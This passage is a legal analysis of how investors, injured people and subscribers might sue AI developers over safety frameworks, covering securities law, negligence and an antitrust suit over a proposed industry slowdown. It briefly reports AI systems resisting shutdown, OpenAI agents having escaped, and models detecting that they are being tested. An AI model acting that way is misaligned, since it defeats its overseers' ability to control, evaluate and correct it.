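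Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was discussing a merger when it was. Shareholders who sold before the announcement sued. The Court reasoned that in an efficient market the share price reflects what the public knows, so anyone who trades at that price relies on the company's public statements indirectly. Investors can therefore sue over a safety framework they have not read. This presumption of reliance does not help investors in a private company, because its shares have no public market price. But an investor negotiating directly with a developer may well have read the framework and asked about it.

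A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price. Goldman Sachs tried this after investors sued over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first". The investors said these statements had kept the share price too high until 2010, when the government accused the bank of hiding a conflict of interest from buyers of a mortgage investment. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that judges must consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the price. The price's reaction to a specific revelation about one transaction is weak evidence of the effect of a vague boast made years earlier. An appeals court ended the class action in 2023.

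The ruling makes it hard to base a class action on a sentence like "We aim to lead the industry in safety", even if the shares fall sharply after an accident. A precise statement about testing is a better basis because a later disclosure can contradict it directly, but the plaintiff still has to show that the test mattered to investors.

The second kind of claim comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 and covers the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. If the statement contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate, the company is liable to people who bought the shares, even if the mistake was honest. Buyers usually do not have to prove that they relied on the statement. Section 11 applies to a framework published elsewhere only if the company includes it or repeats its claims in the registration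 statement.

Anthropic now has a registration statement. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

People who bought on the stock exchange may struggle to win a Section 11 claim because they have to trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that holders can sell about 3.6 billion other Anthropic shares before the normal waiting periods end, including up to a tenth of most employees' holdings from the first day. Once these shares mix with those from the offering, a buyer may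 be unable to prove that theirs came from the offering.

Section 11 also caps the purchase price used to calculate losses at the offering price. Suppose someone bought at $111.50 and sold at $70 after bad news about safety. They lost $41.50 a share but could recover at most $13, the difference between the $83 offering price and $70. If they had sold at $90, they could recover nothing. The company can reduce the award further by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

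Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company concedes it makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* adds that AI could advance beyond the company's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

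An investor who read this would struggle to claim that Anthropic had promised safe models or reliable tests. A September draft of the prospectus even described models' possible awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess their safety (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing nevertheless downplays the danger and treats controlling AI as a routine problem. He may be right about the tone, but a court would be reluctant to find that a filing with 93 pages of warnings had concealed the danger.

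A company that warns investors about a risk can still mislead them about what has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A federal appeals court let the investors' claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the question. By the same reasoning, a developer may mislead investors if it warns that its tests "could" miss a dangerous ability when it knows that its staff skipped those tests.

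The positive claims in Anthropic's filing also remain open to challenge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company describes strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes designed to block misuse. If those did not exist, the description would be false regardless of any warnings elsewhere in the filing. Congress also gives companies less protection for predictions in a first public offering than in later reports, although judges still take specific warnings into account.

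The warnings protect Anthropic mainly against claims by investors, and they can be used against it in other courts. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted that statement in their complaint.

### People a model has injured

Someone who suffers physical harm will usually sue for negligence or over a defective product. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A safety framework can help the plaintiff prove the first two.

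**Taking on a duty.** American law does not generally require people to protect strangers, but someone who volunteers to do so may have to do it carefully. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1955, a barge ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark, and the owners of its cargo sued. The Court said the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors came to depend on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or to warn them.

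The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law written by judges, professors and lawyers, puts this into two rules. Under Section 323, someone who undertakes a service that another person needs for protection, and performs it carelessly, is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk or the other person relied on the service. Section 324A extends the rule to injured third parties, who can recover if the carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed them, or if somebody relied on the service. Under both rules, a plaintiff can therefore establish liability without proving reliance.

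Suppose a hospital buys an AI system whose developer has promised to test each version for dangerous medical advice. The developer skips the test, the hospital drops its own checks because of the promise, and a nurse gives a patient a fatal dose that the system recommended. The patient's family could sue under section 324A even if the patient had never heard of the framework, because the hospital's reliance would be enough.

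The argument is weaker for a promise to test for biological weapons, because the developer is examining its own product and it is unclear whom the developer is serving. Some courts also require that the defendant had started to do what it promised. The duty extends only as far as the undertaking. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who said silicone breast implants had made them ill sued Dow Chemical, which had studied the safety of silicones for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because its research had not amounted to taking responsibility for the safety of the implants. A developer that promised only to look for cyber risks has probably not taken on a duty to look for biological ones.

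Even if a developer's framework creates no duty, it can help show what a reasonably careful developer would have done. California courts let juries see a defendant's own safety rules for this purpose, although breaking a rule does not prove negligence by itself. Other companies' frameworks are also relevant. Most of the developers in METR's comparison had capability thresholds, and a developer without any would have to explain why.

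Following the industry's custom is not a complete defense. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. The owner pointed out that few tug operators supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every AI developer skipped a cheap and effective test, a jury could still find all of them careless.

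Like SB 53, these rules give a developer some reason to write a vague framework. But a developer that writes nothing still has to explain to a jury why it took fewer precautions than its rivals.

Plaintiffs can sometimes sue the organization that wrote a safety standard. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man had caught HIV from blood he received during heart surgery in 1984. The association set standards for most American blood banks and had not recommended an available test that would have screened out some infected donors. New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed patients a duty of care because it had sought responsibility for the safety of the blood supply and because it inspected and accredited the banks that followed its standards. The jury had put 30% of the blame on the association.

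A California appeals court decided the opposite in 1999, in a suit against the same association by a child who had also caught HIV from a transfusion. The court gave weight to how uncertain the science had been at the time. An organisation that sets standards for AI testing could make a similar argument today. It would be more exposed to liability if developers had to meet its standards to gain accreditation than if it only published advice.

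The best-known injury case over ChatGPT is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide that April. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and breach of the Unfair Competition Law.

The parents use OpenAI's own documents to argue that the company knew a safer way to build the product. They say OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in its 2022 guidelines to refuse to discuss self-harm, and in a May 2024 version to stay in the conversation instead. Like Florida, they allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. They say it did so to release the model before a Google announcement. The parents must show that the design was defective or careless and that it contributed to Adam's death. They do not have to prove that he read or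 relied on the guidelines.

A company may have good reasons for changing such a rule, since abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager could also be dangerous. The older guideline shows that OpenAI had considered a different approach, but the parents would still have to prove that the earlier approach would have been safer. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said that Adam got around its protections in breach of its terms of use. No ruling on OpenAI's liability is publicly known.

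More families have sued since. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* announced several negligence suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and accused the company of ignoring its own internal research. In May, Tech Justice Law had announced a suit by parents who blame ChatGPT's medical advice for their son's fatal overdose. Around the start of June, a California court combined twelve product liability cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, so one judge's rulings on the company's documents could affect many families.

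Plaintiffs may eventually need such documents less. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the injured person should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This is not the law, so for now a plaintiff who can show that the developer broke its own safety rule has a considerable advantage over one who must use expert testimony to establish what good practice was.

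### Who could sue Example Labs

Suppose again that Example Labs skipped the biological weapons test on Model Two, and that it had recently sold shares to the public. Its sign-up page and registration statement both included Clause 1, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release".

A subscriber who read the clause and would otherwise have chosen a rival has a reasonable claim for part of the subscription price. Clause 4, which reserves the right to amend, doesn't excuse the false statement. A campaign group would have more trouble. It might try to base its claim on SB 53, but Model Two is probably too small for that statute to cover.

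The registration-statement claim is the most straightforward because the buyer need not prove reliance or dishonesty. Example Labs would probably argue that one test on its smaller model was immaterial to a company with $3 billion in revenue. Someone hurt by a biological weapon could have the weakest case despite having the worst injury, because they would have to prove that the attacker used Model Two, that the test would have revealed the danger, and that Example Labs would then have stopped the attacker from getting help.

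Clause 3, the conditional promise to pause, matters mainly to investors. If Example Labs had never worked out what threshold T was, investors could argue that the clause misrepresented its plans.

| Claimant | Statement | Is reliance necessary? | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Clause 1 on the sign-up page | Yes, by the subscriber who leads the case | Proving that the clause affected the purchase |
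| Campaign group | Clause 1, enforced through SB 53 | No, if it objects to the missing test and not to a false statement | Showing diverted resources, and SB 53 probably doesn't cover Model Two |
| Investor suing for fraud | Clause 1 | The court can presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market | Proving that the company knew the clause was false or was reckless |
| Investor suing for fraud | Clause 2, "We aim to lead the industry in safety" | The court can presume it, but the company can rebut this | The statement is puffery and too generic to affect the price |
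| Investor suing for fraud | Clause 3 | The court can presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market | Proving that the company never had a real plan to pause |
| Buyer of newly issued shares | Clause 1 in the registration statement | Usually not | Materiality, and tracing the shares to the offering |
| Person injured by a biological weapon | Clause 1 | Not if skipping the test increased the risk | Proving that the test would have prevented the attack |

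## Deciding whether rivals' commitments amount to an agreement

A competition claim doesn't require anyone to have read or believed a safety framework. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on dealings between competitors, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 therefore need to prove that the companies agreed on something, but they don't need to find a false statement.

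Lawyers call such an agreement concerted action. The companies need not have written it down or made it enforceable. Without concerted action, Section 1 does not apply, however much the companies' conduct hurts their customers. Four developers may each stop training for a year if each makes that decision separately. If they decide together, a court has to determine whether the restraint was unreasonable, and it would consider any safety justification in doing so.

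### Parallel conduct and common schemes

Competitors often behave alike because they face the same conditions. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a new suburban cinema near Baltimore asked the major film distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. The distributors gave commercial reasons for preferring the downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. It held that parallel conduct is not itself an agreement, even if each company knows what the others are doing.

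Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts at the start of a case that make an agreement plausible, not just possible. In that case, customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive, who had said publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court ruled the complaint inadequate because each company had obvious reasons of its own not to expand.

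Companies can form an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed its films after their first run. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and took part. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court said a plaintiff must prove "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

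When there is no direct evidence of a commitment, courts look for extra facts, or "plus factors", that make independent action a less likely explanation:

- the conduct would have hurt each company unless its rivals did the same;
- the companies had talked privately, or one had invited the others to act;
- a few companies control most of the market;
- the companies changed course suddenly and at about the same time;
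- they had colluded before.

Two rulings from September 2026 show how much these facts matter. A federal judge in Illinois let customers proceed with claims against twelve makers of containerboard, the material for cardboard boxes, over price increases totalling about 30%. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) notes that the judge gave particular weight to the timing of one increase. Prices in the industry had not risen for two and a half years, and then the manufacturers added $50 a ton on a single day. In New York, another judge dismissed claims against three makers of concrete additives. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026), the plaintiffs had described talks between French executives but had not shown parallel pricing in the United States or a conspiracy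 that reached it.

The frontier AI industry has several plus factors even if nobody has colluded. There are few leading developers, their executives meet at summits, and a developer that slows down alone loses ground. The last factor is weaker evidence of an agreement than it seems, because a company may also slow down on its own to avoid a disaster for which it would be liable.

### A scale from copied frameworks to a signed pause

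The more an arrangement ties one developer's conduct to another's, the easier it is to prove an agreement.

| Arrangement | Evidence of an agreement | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frameworks with similar text | None without further facts | Low |
| Conditional promises ("if others do") | Matching promises from rivals, or talks about the terms | Low alone, higher if rivals respond |
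| A shared evaluator | Each developer knows the others have accepted the same terms | Depends on whether one developer's result restricts another |
| A joint standard | The standard itself | Depends on what the standard restricts |
| A signed pause | The signed document | High |

Copying is common and usually harmless. METR publicly proposed safety frameworks, and most companies that adopted one could have done so without speaking to each other. Even the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies made together, left each signatory to set its own thresholds.

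Conditional promises are harder to classify because each is one company's statement but also tells rivals how that company would respond to them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research institute said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

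An airline case shows how courts might treat a commitment that depends on what a rival does. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that AirTran had not introduced a fee for the first checked bag because Delta had not, and that it would strongly consider doing so if Delta did. Within three weeks, both airlines announced a $15 fee. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge found it plausible that the airlines had an agreement. After years of evidence gathering, the airlines won without a trial in 2017 because the passengers could not rule out that each had decided independently. A conditional promise may therefore expose companies to a long and expensive lawsuit even if they eventually win.

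The FTC can act before rivals reach an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, which can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act even if nobody accepts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover an invitation that the rival ignores.

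Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, designed a pause in four versions, which fall at different points on the scale. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. The versions differ in what makes a developer pause:

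1. public pressure alone;
2. an agreement among the developers;
3. a single auditor that tests everybody's models, with each developer agreeing to pause if any model fails;
4. a law.

Felstead considers a voluntary pause low-risk because each developer decides for itself. An agreement among developers to pause carries the most risk, since they would be promising one another to limit what they supply. A pause required by law largely avoids the problem because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. He points out that the notification, verification and penalties for leaving that make a pause effective would also help to prove an agreement, since they would be evidence of its terms.

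Recent cases about pricing software are a useful guide to how courts might treat rivals that share an auditor. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that used the same company's software to recommend room prices. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, so the court considered only whether the hotels' separate software licences restrained trade, and it held that they did not. The hotels could reject the recommendations, and the guests did not claim on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

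By contrast, a judge in Tennessee let renters go ahead with a lawsuit in 2023 against landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting software. The renters alleged that each landlord gave RealPage private data knowing that its competitors were doing the same and that RealPage would use all the data to recommend rents.

By analogy, two developers can probably hire the same evaluator to check their models separately. The arrangement becomes much riskier if the evaluator shares one developer's test results with the other, or if a failure at one company obliges the other to stop. Felstead thinks separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but warns that they can still work as a joint restraint when one company's failure holds back another's product.

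With a joint standard, the agreement is usually obvious and the dispute is about its effect. For example, the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 plainly acted together, but they endorsed controls and audits, not a slower pace. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a possible standard that is more restrictive, under which a model that shows a dangerous ability must pass agreed safety tests before its developer can continue. Such a standard could delay competing products.

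### The pacing essay and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed something near the top of this scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI's growing role in building its own successors and the July attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that developers must slow down. He was not calling for a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and proposed three steps:

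1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". He wrote that the government could help by mediating between the companies, or at least issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

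Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The subscribers allege that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had already proposed.

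Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the complaint. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 15 September the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

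Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. Their only claim is under Section 1. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss). They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan found only executives' public statements and press reports in the complaint, with no leaked documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

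The subscribers also allege private coordination. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they point to a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July. They also cite a July statement in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google executives acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The defendants' responses were due in mid-October. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its dispute to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October. Levine lists an initial case conference for 23 December. No ruling is publicly known on SpaceXAI's request or on whether the subscribers have a valid claim.

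### Whether the public replies were an agreement

*Interstate Circuit* is the subscribers' best precedent. Amodei, like the cinema manager in that case, put the same proposal to all his main competitors, each of whom could see that it called for joint action. His competitors responded within hours. Competitors' public statements can also be used as evidence against them. In 2016 a federal judge let passengers proceed with a claim that four airlines had conspired to limit seats, partly because the airlines' executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline".

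The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* imposed the restrictions, but it is unclear what the AI companies accepted. "I agree with Dario" can mean that Altman shared Amodei's opinion or that he was promising to act on it. Altman's only clear promise on 12 September was to admit evaluators, and Holland & Knight notes that this step does not require competitors to coordinate. Evaluators also don't limit the pace of development. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

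Musk's position became even less clear when he later said, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A joint decision to withhold products could be a serious restraint, but Musk was describing what companies might do and did not say they had agreed to do it.

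None of the reported replies sets a limit on computing power, a delay between models or a start date. An agreement can be informal, but a court needs some idea of what the companies agreed to do. The public posts alone are probably too vague to prove a conspiracy.

The subscribers treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were breaking the law. The inference is weak because a cautious company might ask for a waiver even if it thinks its plan is legal. Altman's refusal to wait looks worse, but he was talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence" about safety, which could mean audits as easily as a slowdown.

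The private meetings matter more than the posts. If the working group discussed release dates or training limits, the posts would look like public confirmation of a private deal, but if it discussed only how to test models, the subscribers would have little evidence beyond the posts. Alleging that the group met regularly could be enough for the case to survive a motion to dismiss, though *Twombly* makes this uncertain because competitors can meet for many lawful reasons.

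Later slowdowns might also become evidence of an agreement. OpenAI paused some training in September, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. The companies can point to separate reasons, particularly OpenAI, whose agents had escaped. Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's latest steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also in November. That description helps the company, but a court would still look at how Anthropic made the decisions.

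### Asking the government for rules

The companies have a partial defense in the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even if they want a law that would hurt their rivals. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against the trucking industry, and the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply.

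Much of what the AI executives said falls under this protection. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that the most effective way to pace development is to regulate all American frontier developers. He was also petitioning the government when he asked for an antitrust waiver. The July statement is partly protected too, because it called on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

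The antitrust protection for petitioning the government doesn't cover a private agreement that companies carry out while they wait for a law. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was not protected petitioning, because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to pressure the government. If AI developers jointly slowed down to encourage Congress to regulate, their agreement would be unprotected for the same reason.

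Setting private standards does not automatically count as petitioning the government. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. They argued that many states routinely turned the code into law, but the Court denied them antitrust immunity. Amodei's call for regulation therefore has a stronger claim to immunity than his statement, in the same essay, that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

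The subscribers drafted their case to avoid this defense. They say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune. They also don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They oppose rivals agreeing that competition is "too dangerous", a decision they say antitrust law does not leave to the companies, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*. Even protected statements can sometimes be used as evidence of why companies did something else, so *Noerr-Pennington* would not necessarily keep the essay out of the case.

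### Whether slower progress injures subscribers

A private plaintiff also has to prove antitrust injury, meaning a loss that results from the harm to competition. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), where bowling-alley owners had sued a large company for buying failing competitors and keeping them open. The Court threw out the owners' damages award because they had lost business only from facing more competition.

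Subscribers who get a worse product because rivals stopped competing have the kind of injury an antitrust claim requires. The idea that an agreement to slow innovation can harm buyers is also well established. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the carmakers settled.

Proving the size of the loss is much harder. Levine explains that the subscribers claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. To calculate this, an economist would have to estimate which models the companies would have released without the alleged agreement, when, and how much more subscribers would have valued them. That value would vary among subscribers, since a programmer might value a better model highly while someone who uses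 a chatbot for recipes might not notice the improvement.

Facebook users had a similar problem in a California lawsuit. They claimed Facebook would have paid them for their data if it had faced more competition, and their economist estimated the payment at $5 a month. In 2025 a federal judge rejected that estimate as unreliable and refused to let the users sue as a class. Unlike the Facebook users, the AI subscribers paid for a product, but their hypothetical alternative is just as difficult to price.

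The subscribers' timing makes a damages claim even harder. They sued six days after the essay, and Levine reports that they concede the alleged agreement had not yet affected released products. A deal made in September cannot have caused people who subscribed before then to overpay, although an earlier deal in July would give them slightly more to claim. The subscribers argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

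An injunction requires less than damages do, because a plaintiff only has to show a threatened loss that an antitrust violation is likely to cause. The subscribers' request to stop the alleged agreement is therefore stronger than their request for money, but they would still have to prove that the agreement exists and is likely to slow the products they buy.

### Example Labs' conditional pause

Clause 3 reads: "We will pause training at threshold T if the other leading developers do the same." If Example Labs wrote and published this clause on its own, it is a conditional promise, not an agreement. It would still be only a promise if three rivals later copied the sentence without contacting Example Labs, although the matching wording would raise questions about whether the companies had coordinated.

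Suppose instead that Example Labs sent the clause to those rivals and asked them to adopt it. If they adopted it within a week, the case would look much more like *Interstate Circuit*. If they ignored the request, there would be no agreement under Section 1, but the FTC could investigate the request as an invitation to collude.

The clause's vagueness partly protects the company, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that the rivals had accepted any particular terms. If the companies met to define T and decide how to verify a pause, they would make the promise more useful for safety, but they would also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement.

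California's SB 53 would not solve this problem. The statute could require Example Labs to honour clause 3 for Model One, but it does not require any developer to promise a pause. A company that agreed on the clause with its rivals therefore could not easily argue that the state was responsible for the result.

The potential damages are large even if each subscriber loses little. If an unlawful pause made each of Example Labs' five million subscriptions worth $1 less a month for a year, the total loss would be $60 million, and trebling would raise the damages to $180 million. The subscribers would not need to have read clause 3, but they would need evidence that the pause reduced the value of their subscriptions by that $1 a month.

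## Weighing safety against lost competition in American law

A plaintiff who proves that Example Labs and its rivals made an agreement has not yet won the case. Almost any contract restrains somebody, and since 1911 the Supreme Court has read Section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. The companies will want the judge to count safety in favour of their agreement, and whether they succeed depends heavily on which of two tests the judge applies.

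### Choosing the test

Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the agreement raised a price or delayed a product, and the defendants can't offer a justification. The rule covers agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output. Judges have seen many such agreements and found so little good in them that they no longer examine the merits of each one.

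Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, looking at how the agreement affected competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that most American antitrust cases fall under this test.

Which legal test applies often depends on whether the restriction supports some joint activity. If two developers build a shared testing laboratory and promise not to leak each other's results, the promise restricts them but helps the laboratory work. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. A promise to release fewer models that supports no joint activity is a "naked" restraint. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* distinguishes companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables from companies that agree to slow down together.

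A joint pause looks like a naked restraint because it consists entirely of competitors agreeing to stop developing or releasing products. One argument the companies could still make for the rule of reason is that the arrangement is new. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a licence that covered thousands of songs at a single price, partly because courts had little experience with such arrangements. A pause that begins when a model fails a safety test is at least as unfamiliar to courts.

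The other ground comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). American universities had limited how many football games each could sell to television. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless the competitors agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers would have trouble arguing that their product also depends on an agreement, since they already sell models without a pause. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help them make that argument.

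Judges sometimes take a middle course called a "quick look". If anyone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an agreement harms customers, the plaintiff can skip the detailed market study and the defendants must justify the agreement at once.

### Who has to prove what

The Supreme Court set out the steps of the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a defined market, to the cost of customers. A delayed product is direct evidence. Without direct evidence, the plaintiff can show that the companies have power over the market and explain how the agreement harms competition.
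2. The companies must then show a procompetitive benefit, such as a better product or more output.
3. If they do, the plaintiff must show that they could reasonably have achieved the benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

If the plaintiff fails at the third step, some courts then weigh the harm against the benefit. These courts include the federal appeals court that covers California, where the subscribers have sued.

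Most plaintiffs fail at the first step. In 2021 the Supreme Court cited a count in which courts had decided 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, or 90%, because the plaintiff failed at that step. Defendants therefore fight hard to avoid the per se rule.

The first step would probably be easier than usual against the leading AI developers, because there are so few of them. The developers could reply that customers can switch to foreign models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that the American lead is four to six months, down from 12 to 18. If that is right, a year's pause might leave customers with good alternatives. It would also do less for safety, since others would be building the dangerous models.

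### What happened when other industries wrote their own rules

In the 1930s, manufacturers of cheap dresses copied expensive designs, and the designers had no patents or copyrights to stop them. The Fashion Originators' Guild organised a boycott of shops that stocked copies. It sent shoppers to inspect the shops and ran tribunals to rule on disputes. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them because the Guild's members threatened to stop supplying them. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the Guild in 1941. It said competitors could not band together to punish copying, even if the copying was unlawful. AI developers would run the same legal risk if they persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to a reckless rival.

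A safety seal can also lead to a boycott. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and approved the ones that passed. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the maker of a ceramic heater alleged that the association had twice rejected the heater after unfair tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed under the per se rule, though nobody had yet proved that the tests were unfair. The Court has since narrowed that rule for boycotts, so a judge might now apply the rule of reason to the same facts.

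A federal appeals court upheld a product standard in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988). The institute certified the rods that drive pumps in oil wells and refused to certify rods that Consolidated made by a new method. The court ruled for the institute because oil companies remained free to buy uncertified rods. An association doesn't restrain trade merely by giving an unfavourable opinion that buyers respect. By this reasoning, AI developers take much less risk by publishing a joint standard and saying which models meet it than by agreeing to shut out the models that fail.

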